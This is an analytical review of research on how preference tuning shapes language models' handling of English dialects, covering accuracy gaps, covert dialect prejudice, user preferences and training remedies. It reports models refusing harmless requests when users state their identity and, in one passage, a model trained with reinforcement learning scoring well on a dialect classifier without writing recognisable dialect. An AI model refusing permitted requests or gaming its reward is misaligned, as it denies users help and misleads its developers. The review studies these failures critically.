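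Before any tuning, the base version of OLMo-2-7B already matched varieties more as their prestige rose, with a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.85 after DPO. These correlations add little beyond the fact that models copy spelling more readily than grammar. The six varieties fall into three tiers of prestige, with four tied at the bottom, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.85, and it is at least 0.78 whenever the two spelling varieties are matched more than the other four.

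The source of the penalty on AAE is unclear. Kou and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected replies to AAE prompts in the preference data contained about the same amount of AAE, and exactly the same amount in 87% of pairs. If judges were rejecting replies for using AAE, the rejected replies would contain more of it. The penalty may be a side effect of a general push towards polished prose, but the study doesn't test this.

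### Is a standard reply a cost at all?

A convergence ratio near zero harms users only if they want a higher one. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE which dialect they wanted a model to use in seven situations, including a work assistant, customer service, email and text messages. The options were always standard English, always AAE, automatic matching, a switch that the user controls, or no preference. Standard English and the switch were the most popular answers overall. Participants leaned towards standard English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

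The convergence ratio measures automatic matching, so a ratio of 1 would be the wrong target for many of these people, who wanted to decide for themselves whether a model matched their dialect.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had AAE speakers judge dialogues. They took 100 conversations with people in roles such as doctor, teacher and shop assistant, and had three language models rewrite those people's lines in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who often used AAE then rated the results. The standard English version scored best on every quality, most clearly on trustworthiness and suitability for the role, and heavy AAE scored worst.

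This is weaker evidence against matching than it looks, because the researchers rewrote only the chatbot's lines and left the patient's in standard English. The students were judging a doctor who uses AAE with a patient who doesn't, which many people would find odd in a human doctor too. They were also reading someone else's conversation. A fairer test would let AAE speakers write to the chatbot in their own words.

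The quality of the AAE may also matter. In the heavy versions, the models often respelled words to suggest pronunciation, on average more than three times per turn, and raters remarked that most models sounded like a young man, although the instructions described a middle-aged woman. Sandoval and colleagues also found that models overused AAE features. They asked 228 Black Americans to judge passages in which a person or a model continued a real interview or tweet. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants rated the presence of AAE features at 0.18 for the people interviewed and 1.18 for GPT-4o mini. They didn't generally find the models' AAE mocking, but their average rating for mockery was 0.14 for Llama 3's tweets, compared with −0.79 for tweets by people.

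The result changed when Finch and colleagues gave the chatbot a voice. The eight raters preferred an African American voice to a standard American one, and liked it best with standard wording. With so few raters this is weak evidence, but it suggests that wanting a chatbot to sound familiar is separate from wanting it to use dialect grammar.

These preferences may themselves be a product of discrimination. Employers and schools have long penalised AAE, and people who have learned to keep it out of formal settings may not want a machine to use it there. Finch and colleagues suggest instead that users expect standard English because technology has always used it, and that their preferences could change with exposure. Neither explanation justifies a developer overriding what people say they want now. Both are reasons to offer a switch, which leaves the standard reply in place for those who prefer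 it.

A reply in standard English doesn't itself make AAE speakers change how they write, but they do have to rephrase when the system misunderstands them. Sandoval and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers had to adapt their speech before language technology would understand them, which they found frustrating and alienating. They also cite research on older Black adults who expected trouble with voice assistants and were reluctant to use them for health questions. Some of this work concerns speech recognition, where error rates for Black speakers have been nearly double those for white speakers, so it may overstate the burden of typing to a chatbot.

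### Indian and Nigerian users

The best evidence on Indian and Nigerian English speakers is still the ratings that Fleisig and colleagues collected. Indian English speakers gave GPT-3.5 some of its worst marks. Of all the groups, they found its replies the most formal and the least warm and friendly, and only Jamaican speakers found theirs comparably demeaning. Nigerian speakers rated their replies about as natural as American and British speakers rated theirs, or slightly more so, but they also found them particularly stereotyping.

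Those ratings measure how people felt about the replies, not which English they would have chosen. The speakers also came through Prolific, a survey platform that doesn't operate in India or Nigeria, so most of them probably lived in Europe or North America. Someone who has moved to London may react differently to a stiff, standard reply than someone in Lagos who uses that style at work every day.

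Spelling may be the most practical complaint. About 59% of the Indian messages used British spelling, but only about 9% of GPT-3.5's replies to them did. A student or clerk who pastes these replies into a document that follows British conventions has to correct the spelling. The commercial chatbots of 2026 keep more of a British user's spelling than OLMo-2-7B does, but Kou and colleagues didn't test Indian or Nigerian English. A message in Indian English may also contain no distinctively British spelling for a model to match.

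Dialect speakers probably lose more when a model writes in their name than when it replies to them in standard English, because a suggestion they accept replaces their own words. Kou and colleagues cite research in which AI suggestions pulled Indian writers towards Western styles and AI rewriting erased features of South Asian English.

### Wrong answers from a shopping assistant

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested whether Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's shopping app, gave users what they asked for. The researchers typed in 720 questions by hand. The questions, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean, came from lists that Amazon had published. A program converted them into AAE and into Indian, Singapore, Appalachian and Chicano English, and the researchers also tried versions in lower case, without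 punctuation and with typing errors. They recorded whether each answer was wrong and whether it was unsure, meaning that Rufus asked for clarification or said it did not have the information.

Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in AAE, Indian English and Singapore English than to prompts in SAE. It also gave unsure responses significantly more often in Indian and Singapore English, but not in AAE. Typing errors worsened these problems, particularly in Singapore English.

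Much of the harm came from how Rufus handled questions without *is*, which AAE and Singapore English allow. When a question about a particular product included *is*, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). Without *is*, it failed in 25 of 36 (69%), because it searched for other products instead of answering.

The missing *is* can't explain the errors in Indian English, because the atlas of English grammar behind the program doesn't list that feature as common there. The errors it does cause may also come more from routing than from understanding. "This jacket machine washable" looks a lot like a search query, and Rufus treated it as one. SAE speakers also drop *is* from casual questions, so they would sometimes get the same error, though presumably less often.

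Since the questions were rule-made, how much real shoppers lose depends on how often they drop *is* when they type to Rufus.

The audit also doesn't show that preference tuning caused the errors. Rufus combines Amazon's own language model with a system that looks up products and reviews, and the researchers could see only the final answer. They built a rough copy from GPT-4o mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The copy had no access to Amazon's catalogue, yet it also gave unsure answers more often when the questions were in dialect. At least some of the trouble therefore seems to come from the language model rather than the product search, although the researchers can't tell from the copy which stage of the model's training is responsible.

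## Does preference tuning remove prejudice against dialect speakers or hide it?

Preference tuning can make a model write more favourably about Black Americans, but there is little sign that it weakens models' negative associations with AAE. Those associations can exist before preference tuning, which seems mostly to leave them unchanged, so "hide" is probably the wrong word. But a developer who checks only what a model writes openly about race will see an improvement that AAE speakers don't fully benefit from.

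### How matched-guise probing works

Linguists have used the matched-guise technique since about 1960 to study attitudes that people might not admit to. Listeners hear the same message in two accents or dialects and describe the speakers. Since the content doesn't change, any consistent difference in the descriptions reflects what the listeners think of speakers of each accent or dialect.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, turned this into a test for language models called matched-guise probing. They took AAE tweets, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and their SAE translations. They put each text into a prompt that never mentions race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word.

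For an adjective $x$, the association score averages over $n$ pairs of texts:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid v(a_i))}{P(x\mid v(s_i))}$$

Here $a_i$ is an AAE text, $s_i$ is its SAE twin and $v$ is the prompt around them. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.12% after each AAE text and 0.10% after its twin, the score is $\log 1.2 \approx 0.18$. A positive score means the adjective is more strongly associated with AAE than with SAE, and a negative score means the reverse. The researchers averaged over several prompts because small changes in wording can shift the probabilities unpredictably.

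They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Kondapally and colleagues. They also ran the test on unrelated AAE and SAE tweets. This version is less controlled but closer to real use, since two job applicants rarely write the same thing in two dialects. Researchers call prejudice "covert" when dialect alone brings it out, and "overt" when it appears in response to a prompt that names a racial group.

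### Traits, jobs and court decisions

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models from five families, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback. Developers have since replaced all 12 models, so the results describe the models of that time.

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three surveys between 1933 and 1969 in which American students chose words to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

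The researchers report that the covert associations were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in an experiment. The comparison is loose because the students described a whole group, while the models described the writer of one casual tweet. The contrast between GPT-4's two lists is better evidence.

In the employment test, the average association between AAE and 84 occupations was −0.046, so a typical job was about 4.5% less probable after an AAE text than after an SAE text. The jobs most strongly tied to SAE, such as professor and psychologist, mostly require a degree. The jobs most strongly tied to AAE included cook, soldier and guard. The association with AAE explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

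Two further tests used hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models gave conviction a higher probability than acquittal in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, the models gave a death sentence a higher probability than life in prison in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases.

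A general bias against nonstandard or messy text doesn't seem to explain these results. The researchers tested Appalachian English and text with added noise, and neither accounted for the pattern. Each of eight AAE features, such as *ain't* and the dropped *is*, also brought out the stereotypes when tested alone.

### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, to find out what the feedback changes. In the table, strength measures how strongly a model associates stereotypes about African Americans with the group when it is named, or with African American English (AAE). Favourability measures how positive the adjectives the model associates with either one are, on a scale from −2 to 2.

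| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open stereotypes, strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | −0.254 | Yes |
| Open stereotypes, favourability | −0.221 | 1.047 | +1.268 | Yes |
| Covert stereotypes, strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | +0.034 | No |
| Covert stereotypes, favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | +0.117 | No |

(The journal version prints GPT-3's open favourability as +0.221. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), has −0.221, and only the negative value fits the test statistic in both versions.)

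The open associations improved greatly, while the covert ones showed no significant change. A rough 95% interval for the change in covert strength, calculated from the published averages, runs from −0.03 to +0.10. Since the starting value was 0.153, the true change could be anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about three-fifths. This comparison therefore doesn't establish the warning in the article's discussion that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice.

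The study also doesn't show that human feedback turned open prejudice into covert prejudice. GPT-3, which came before that training, already associated AAE with "dirty", "ignorant", "stupid", "loud" and "lazy". GPT-3.5 associated it with "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". The researchers argue that the open and covert associations are fundamentally different kinds of bias. If so, the training reduced the open bias and failed to address the covert bias, which isn't quite the same as hiding prejudice.

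The cause is also uncertain, because GPT-3.5 had been through SFT as well as preference tuning, and OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training between the two models.

An auditor who asked both models only about Black people would credit the newer one with a gain of 1.27 points in favourability. Someone who writes in AAE and never mentions race would encounter the covert associations, where the measured gain is 0.12 points, with a rough interval from −0.34 to +0.58. AAE speakers still benefit when a model stops writing insults about Black people. In terms of the alignment tax, they gain less than the audit suggests, but there is no firm evidence of a regression.

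### Researchers who did the tuning themselves

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested this more directly by probing models before and after training. They applied three methods to the base model Llama 3 8B: DPO, ORPO and RLOO. ORPO also learns from preference pairs but needs no reference model. RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt (four here) and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. The rewards came from OffsetBias 8B, one of the reward models that Mire and colleagues found less accurate on AAE.

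The preference data was HH-RLHF, whose pairs cover helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also ran DPO on Mistral 7B, and on Llama after SFT with 100,000 examples. For two more runs, they used GPT-3.5 to translate all or half of the preference data into AAE.

The table shows the average change in association scores over all personality traits. A positive number means the traits moved towards AAE, or towards Black people in the open test.

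| Training | Covert, matched tweets | Covert, unrelated tweets | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, DPO | +0.175 | −0.026 | −0.365 |
| Llama 3, SFT and then DPO | +0.053 | +0.044 | −0.032 |
| Llama 3, DPO on AAE data | +0.157 | +0.257 | +0.007 |
| Llama 3, DPO on half AAE data | +0.106 | +0.143 | −0.091 |
| Mistral, DPO | +0.044 | −0.028 | −0.116 |

A change of +0.175 makes the average trait about 19% more probable after AAE, relative to SAE, than it was before. The average includes compliments as well as insults, so this isn't a rise in prejudice. To measure prejudice, Barnhart and colleagues plotted each trait's score against its favourability. An unbiased model would produce a flat line at zero, but Llama 3 produced a U-shaped curve, with both very bad and very good traits associated with AAE and neutral ones with SAE. None of the three methods changed this shape much. Training for three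 passes over the data, or using two other preference datasets, didn't change the covert pattern much either.

This tuning changed open associations more easily than covert ones, but it didn't make them favourable. In every model the researchers charted, the five traits most strongly associated with African Americans were still negative on average. So the tuning neither removed the covert associations nor produced the favourable open ones seen in GPT-3.5. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which has had far more post-training, came closer to a flat line, but that line was below zero, meaning the model associated nearly all traits with SAE.

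Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. The averages support this only partly. DPO changed the open trait score by 0.032 after SFT and by 0.365 without it, but in two of the six comparisons on traits and jobs, the average change was larger with SFT. The better evidence is that in all six, the changes varied much less from one trait or job to another when SFT came first. Those comparisons probably start from the model after SFT. If so, they leave out any changes SFT itself made, and biases that look rigid under DPO may have already shifted during SFT.

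Most developers apply SFT before preference tuning, so the small changes are probably closer to ordinary practice. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports similarly little change in OLMo 2 1B on a test that compares stereotyping sentences with alternatives. The model's stereotype score for race was 56.7% after SFT and 56.3% after DPO, where 50% would mean no preference.

In these experiments, Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed, so full training might change more. They also didn't choose data that targets dialect, and a model is unlikely to learn to treat two dialects alike from preference data that doesn't reward it for doing so.

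### Does a model have to notice race?

The split between open and covert prejudice may exist because safety training takes effect only when a model recognises that race is involved. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligned but Blind*, using the words "black" and "white" instead of dialect. Some prompts asked Llama 3 70B directly whether it agreed that black goes with, for example, a revolver. Others asked it to pair the two words with objects or traits.

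Alignment cut biased answers to the open questions from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the pairing task, where 50% would mean no bias, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. But "black" and "white" are also colours, and adding a prefix about colour left the figure almost unchanged at 93.6%. Using names such as DeShawn and Jake instead lowered it to 38.5%. Much of the apparent bias in the pairing task may therefore come from associations with the colour black in English.

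Sun, Mao and colleagues then altered the internal activity of a smaller Llama model so that the two words clearly referred to race. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports the idea that recognising race triggers the safer behaviour. The result doesn't show whether a model fails in the same way to connect AAE with race, since a tweet in AAE doesn't contain an ambiguous word like "black".

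Kondapally and colleagues have some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. They sometimes told their three models which dialect each tweet was in, which should have reduced the bias if recognizing the dialect were enough. The label did reduce the bias for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B when the models rated tweets one at a time, but it increased the bias for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini when the models were given both versions together. Perhaps the abbreviation for a dialect doesn't trigger the same trained behavior as the name of a racial group.

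### Why two texts together can look worse than one

The bias generally grew when models in the same study rated the two texts side by side, even though a model that sees both can tell that they mean the same thing. For DeepSeek-V3, the number of traits with an effect size above 0.5 rose from 8 of 12 to 11.

The increase has a few plausible causes. A five-point scale is coarse, so two tweets rated separately may both get a 3 even if the model slightly prefers one. Dialect may stand out more when the tweets are shown side by side, since it is almost the only difference between them, and asking for two sets of ratings may suggest that they should differ.

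Some of the increase in effect size could also come from the model rating more consistently. If the average difference stays at 0.3 points while the standard deviation of the differences falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the effect size rises from 0.5 to 0.75 without any increase in prejudice. But Kondapally and colleagues also measured the average size of the difference within each pair, ignoring its direction, and it grew too. More consistent ratings alone would have made it smaller.

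All three models were already post-trained, so the study shows that post-training didn't remove the bias, but it doesn't show whether post-training changed the bias. The study also shows that the choice of test matters, because an audit that rates one text at a time could pass a model that shows more bias when it ranks people.

### Would these associations affect a real decision?

The main objection to all these probes is that a shift in an adjective's probability may never affect anyone. A word whose probability rises from 0.10% to 0.12% will still almost never appear in an answer. The probes also don't resemble real decisions, since employers don't ask a model to complete "a person who says … tends to be" and courts don't decide cases on one tweet.

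The newest probe, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gives this objection some support. All ten models tied AAE more strongly to negative adjectives when describing a possible roommate, but the overall effect size for those adjectives was only 0.18. Swapping "likes red" for "likes blue" also shifted the scores, and the average shifts for dialect were only 3% to 51% larger. Some opposites, such as "dirty" and "clean", both rose for AAE, which is hard to read as a coherent stereotype. The paper cites earlier research in which probability-based measures correlated only weakly with bias in applications. The study didn't compare base models with tuned ones.

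A hiring test supports the same conclusion, though it tested race, not dialect. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports how being Black affected OLMo 3 models' judgments of applicants at each stage of training. The coefficient was 0.020 in the base model, a slight advantage, and between −0.004 and −0.001 at every later stage. A model could still treat a stated race fairly and mark down AAE, so this result doesn't rule out covert prejudice. In the same test, age bias against applicants got worse during SFT, so post-training can affect decisions as well as associations.

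Small preferences matter more, however, when a system ranks many similar people. If two applicants are nearly tied, a slight bias against one person's English could decide who gets the interview. The job and court tests by Hofmann and colleagues are closer to real decisions than lists of adjectives are, but they also make the model choose with almost no evidence. A better test would give models full applications with the same qualifications and a personal statement in either AAE or SAE, and record their decisions before and after tuning. It should also include current commercial models, since the models in these studies are older or smaller.

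### Wrongful refusals and moderation errors

Safety training could also harm dialect speakers more visibly, by making models refuse their harmless requests or flag their harmless posts. Base models rarely refuse anything, so a gap in refusal rates between dialects would be easier to attribute to post-training than a gap in test scores.

The concern comes from research on content moderation. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that posts in AAE were more likely to be labelled offensive. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* summarises a 2021 study by Halevy and colleagues, in which toxicity detectors rated AAE as more toxic than equivalent standard text. The usual methods for removing bias didn't fix the problem. A chatbot could learn the same bias if developers use biased labels or detectors to train it.

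In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) made the best recent measurement of refusals and found only a small difference for AAE. They asked Gemma-3-12B to complete about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Outright refusals were rare. The researchers also counted "soft" refusals, in which the model avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt.

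| How the request began | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no identity given | 4.3% |
| AAE, no identity given | 5.3% |
| Standard English, user states that he is a Black man | 28.6% |
| Standard English, user states that he is a white or Singaporean man | About 19% on average |

The difference between AAE and standard English is 21 replies, which could easily be chance. Stating an identity made a much larger difference, but much of it came from adding any biography at all. Stating that the user was Black accounted for roughly nine of the 24 extra points. Some of the soft refusals may also have been reasonable requests for the full prompt, since the model received only half a sentence, but the user still goes without an answer. The other model in the study, Qwen-3-VL-8B, refused nothing.

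This is weak evidence about dialect, because the AAE was a single line of instructions that the researchers wrote with help from a language model. They also report that safeguards can respond less reliably to dialect, which would leave its speakers less protected.

Other work also links refusals to naming a group. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Race and ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals. Gemini refused none in either language. On this evidence, overcautious training penalizes people more for mentioning who they are than for how they write.

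Moderation systems also disagree about reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether the systems could recognise these slurs and found agreement at or below chance, so the same post might stay up on one platform and be removed from another. For African languages, *AfriGuard* (2026) found that specialised safety models both blocked harmless requests and missed harmful ones, so making a filter stricter or looser would reduce one error and increase the other. Neither study compared varieties of English.

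Removing safety training wouldn't necessarily help dialect speakers. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version on questions in AAE. Without the safeguards, accuracy fell by about 1%, so safety training hadn't noticeably weakened the model's reasoning in AAE. The explanations also became simpler, with readability scores 11% higher. The researchers take this as a sign that safeguards restrain a model's tendency to simplify its explanations for people who write in AAE.

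## Can the gap be narrowed, and at whose expense?

Researchers can get models to answer more AAE questions correctly and can train them to write in a user's variety, but no remedy tested so far has closed the accuracy gap. The training experiments of 2026 mostly changed how models write, which doesn't necessarily help them understand dialect. Every remedy also has a drawback, which sometimes falls on the dialect speaker.

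| Remedy | What researchers have shown | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model restate the question in standard English | More correct answers in AAE, and in SAE too | Whoever pays for the extra text and waits for it |
| Add dialect replies to the preference data | More matching of the user's variety, but only with a very large dose | SAE users, who get dialect they didn't use |
| Reward the user's own amount of dialect and penalise excess | More matching without that side effect, in one small model | Users who ask for standard English and still get some dialect |
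| Train on regional English, then reward dialect features | Replies that raters recognise as Indian or British | Everyone, if general ability falls |
| Train on conversations that follow linguists' rules | Better recognition of varieties and of suitable replies | Possibly users who don't want a model to identify their background |
| Give the most weight to the worst-served group | Better results for that group on opinion data | Possibly the majority |

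### Restating the question

The simplest remedy requires no training. Lin and colleagues told models to rephrase each ReDial question in standard English and then answer it. This generally raised scores on the AAE questions, but they remained lower than the models' scores on the standard English questions without the instruction.

Scores on the standard questions generally rose too, so part of the benefit may come from making a model go over the question before it answers, as step-by-step prompting does, rather than from the translation. The rise also means that giving everyone the same instruction won't necessarily narrow the gap.

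Restating makes replies longer, so users wait longer, and those who pay by the token also pay more. Their answers are still less likely to be right than those an SAE speaker gets without restating. A company could add the instruction itself and cover the expense, but users would still wait longer.

The remedy also relies on the same model that misread the question. When GPT-4o read an instruction to use a fixed function name as a general remark, a restatement could easily have dropped the name too. But if the model shows its restatement, the user at least has a chance to catch and correct the mistake.

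### Adding dialect to the preference data

Preference data contains very little dialect, so an obvious idea is to add some. Kou and colleagues tried this with OLMo-2-1B, the smallest model in its line. They took the published SFT version and repeated DPO on 120,000 of the original preference pairs plus a varying number of new ones. In each new pair, the preferred reply was an AAE or Singapore English version of the rejected standard English reply. They trained control models with the same number of extra pairs, but with both replies in standard English.

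The researchers kept some dialect features out of the training data. If a model starts matching users on those features too, it has learned something more general than a list of phrases. The table shows how much the convergence ratio rose on these untrained features.

| Pairs added | Share of all pairs | Gain over control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | None detected | |
| 5,000 | 4% | None detected | |
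| 20,000 | 14% | 0.001 | −0.002 to 0.004 |
| 60,000 | 33% | 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.058 |

The smallest dose is close to the share of prompts with detectable dialect in the original data. A developer who added a few thousand pairs would probably see no effect, at least in a model like this one. The largest dose helped in all four training runs, but the gain varied from 0.023 to 0.090. The models lost little general ability, following 57.9% of precise instructions on the IFEval test, compared with 58.2% for the controls.

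The added dialect also appeared in replies to people who hadn't used any. At the largest dose, replies to SAE requests gained between 0.10 and 1.06 dialect features per 100 words, depending on the run, while the controls gained none. Singapore English users got 1.07 to 9.47 times as much dialect as they had written, while AAE users got less than half as much as they had written. These errors make sense, because the preferred reply in every added pair was the one with more dialect, so none of the pairs showed the model when to stop adding it.

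### Rewarding the right amount

Kou and colleagues then designed pairs that do show the model when to stop, which they call calibrated accommodation pairs. A program takes the model's own reply to the SAE version of a request and rewrites it in two ways, once with about as much dialect as the user's request contains and once with dialect in every sentence. The original reply and the two rewrites make three kinds of pair.

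| What the pair penalises | Request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Share of new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little matching | Dialect | The user's amount of dialect | Standard English | Half |
| Too much matching | Dialect | The user's amount of dialect | Dialect in every sentence | A quarter |
| Imposed dialect | SAE | Standard English | Dialect in every sentence | A quarter |

They again added 60,000 pairs to the same 120,000 and compared the results with those from the controls and from the earlier pairs, which rewarded only dialect. The untrained varieties in the table are Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English.

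| Measure | Control | Dialect always preferred | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence, untrained features | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Convergence, untrained varieties | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.155 |
| AAE in replies, relative to the user's | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Singapore English in replies, relative to the user's | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Dialect features per 100 words, SAE users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
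| The same, after a request for standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 58.4% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.5% | 61.0% | 60.6% |

The calibrated pairs largely removed the harm to SAE users, with no measurable loss of general ability. Replies to AAE users still had only about a sixth of the users' own density, perhaps because the program often fell short of its target. Only 39% of its matched replies came within 25% of the user's density, because many replies had too few sentences to rewrite.

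The method met only two of the five criteria that the researchers had set in advance. In one of its failures, the model still used 0.68 dialect features per 100 words when a user added "Please answer in Standard English". This matters a good deal for AAE speakers, because many of the Black Americans whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed wanted standard replies or a way to turn dialect on and off.

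The fourfold gain in convergence over the earlier pairs is also misleading, because those pairs came from an older program with a formatting problem. When the researchers rebuilt them with the new program, convergence rose by 0.201, slightly more than with the calibrated pairs. But the rebuilt pairs made dialect features over ten times as dense in Singapore English replies as in the user's own writing, and added 0.378 features per 100 words to replies to SAE users. Calibration seems to limit the overuse of dialect features rather than strengthen matching.

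With only the pairs that penalise too much matching removed, convergence rose by 0.583, but replies contained 7.36 more dialect features per 100 words than the control's, even after a request for standard English. With only the pairs that protect SAE users removed, convergence rose by just 0.008. Perhaps the model needs training pairs that reject dialect for one user and prefer it for another before it learns that the choice depends on who is asking. If so, protecting SAE users does not conflict with serving dialect users here.

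Learning from comparisons improved convergence, but SFT on the same matched replies did not, and it lowered the instruction-following score by 5.9 points.

The calibrated pairs had a much weaker effect on a second model, Qwen3-8B. They raised convergence by 0.017, below the researchers' minimum of 0.02, while the pairs that always preferred dialect raised it by 0.154. The method's main success was therefore on a single model with a billion parameters. Testing it on other models would not take enormous resources, since all the DPO reruns together used about 185 GPU-hours. But those tests should also include questions with correct answers in dialect, because none of these results shows that the model understands dialect speakers any better.

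### When dialect itself is the reward

Penalising excess matters even more in reinforcement learning, where a model can search for whatever scores well. After continued pretraining on 20 million tokens of regional English, Painter and colleagues tried two approaches to tuning. The general approach, which produced the GLUE and VALUE scores given earlier, used ordinary SFT and then preference tuning on Australian, Indian and Northern British English together. The targeted approach used just one of these varieties for both SFT and preference tuning. Neither approach targeted AAE.

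For GRPO and GSPO, the two reinforcement learning methods, the reward for a reply $y$ was

$$R = 0.8\,\phi_{\text{dial}}(y) + 0.1\,\phi_{\text{comet}}(y,\hat y) + 0.1\,\phi_{\cos}(y,\hat y)$$

$$\phi_{\text{dial}}(y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i\in F} p_i(y)\Big)$$

Here $p_i(y)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply contains dialect feature $i$. The set $F$ has 135 features in the general route and 20 to 38 in the targeted one. The other two terms measure how close the reply is in meaning to a reference answer $\hat y$. The researchers put all three terms on a common scale before adding them.

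Because of the logarithm, each further feature adds less to the reward. Before rescaling, the first feature detected with certainty adds about 0.69 and the tenth about 0.10. But the dialect term never falls as features accumulate, so only the two meaning terms, with a fifth of the weight, can limit how many the model uses. The formula also doesn't include the variety the user wrote in, so a reply in Indian English gets the same dialect reward whether or not the user writes in Indian English.

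GRPO raised the classifier's count of dialect features the most in all three models. But when people picked the most dialectal of three Llama replies, one from each preference method, they most often chose DPO for Indian English (50%) and Northern British English (52%), and GSPO for Australian English (36%). GRPO also had no consistent advantage over the targeted model after SFT alone. For Llama and Qwen, GRPO's replies had the fewest visible dialect markers in a separate count that didn't use the reward. GRPO seems to have trained the models to score well on the classifier rather than to write recognisable dialect. The human evidence is limited, with two raters per variety, 25 prompts and only modest agreement.

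Targeted training had a noticeable effect. Excluding ties, raters judged the targeted SFT model more dialectal than an ordinary assistant in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but in only 48% for Australian English. More dialectal replies aren't necessarily better, though. One reply from a British-targeted model, about the best advice it had received, mentions decisions that "align with me core values". Some people in northern England say *me* for *my*, but it sounds odd in such a formal sentence.

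These methods can also damage abilities unrelated to dialect. The table shows the general route's scores on the BBH reasoning tasks at every stage.

| Model | Start | Continued pretraining | SFT | DPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 30.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 74.2 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 48.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 45.5 |

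Llama lost about a third of its score between SFT and GRPO. A loss like this affects everyone who uses the model, including the dialect speakers it was meant to help. The loss isn't inevitable, since DPO raised Llama's score slightly and all three methods raised Qwen's and Gemma's. Qwen's jump of about 20 points is hard to explain as better reasoning, and changes this large in both directions may partly reflect how the models format their answers.

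Tuning a model to help one variety can also lower its performance on another. When DPO targeted Australian English, it lowered Qwen's score on the AAE version of GLUE from 55.9 to 50.0 but raised Llama's by 1.6 points.

### What users write and what models should write

Both training projects used grammatical features from eWAVE, an atlas of English varieties, as a guide to how a model should write. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) questioned that choice. It is separate from the similarly named project by Painter and colleagues, and covers nine national varieties, including Indian and Nigerian English but not AAE.

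Native linguists, or three speakers from different backgrounds where no specialist could be found, judged how common each feature is among users and whether a model should use it. Depending on the variety, the annotators ruled out up to 90% of the atlas's features for models. For example, all of them said that people often use *like* as a filler, but none wanted a model to do so.

The researchers then had language models rewrite conversations under these rules, and asked other native speakers which replies they preferred from an assistant. Across six varieties, speakers chose replies with only model-appropriate features in 81% of comparisons and replies with users' features in 4%. The figures were 91% and 8% for Nigerian English and 53% and 6% for Indian English, where many speakers had no preference. The comparison didn't include a plain American reply, so it doesn't show that Nigerians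 prefer a local style to a standard one.

Even so, the result is another reason not to aim for a convergence ratio of 1. A model could use local spelling and vocabulary without copying most of the user's grammar. For Indian users, whose messages often contain British spelling, that might fix a real annoyance with little risk of sounding like mockery.

Oh and colleagues also used the conversations for supervised fine-tuning of two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. On one-turn conversations, accuracy at naming the variety and at picking the suitable reply rose from about 30% to about 90%. On real text from six countries, Qwen's accuracy at naming the variety, out of nine options, rose from 38.9% to 58.3%.

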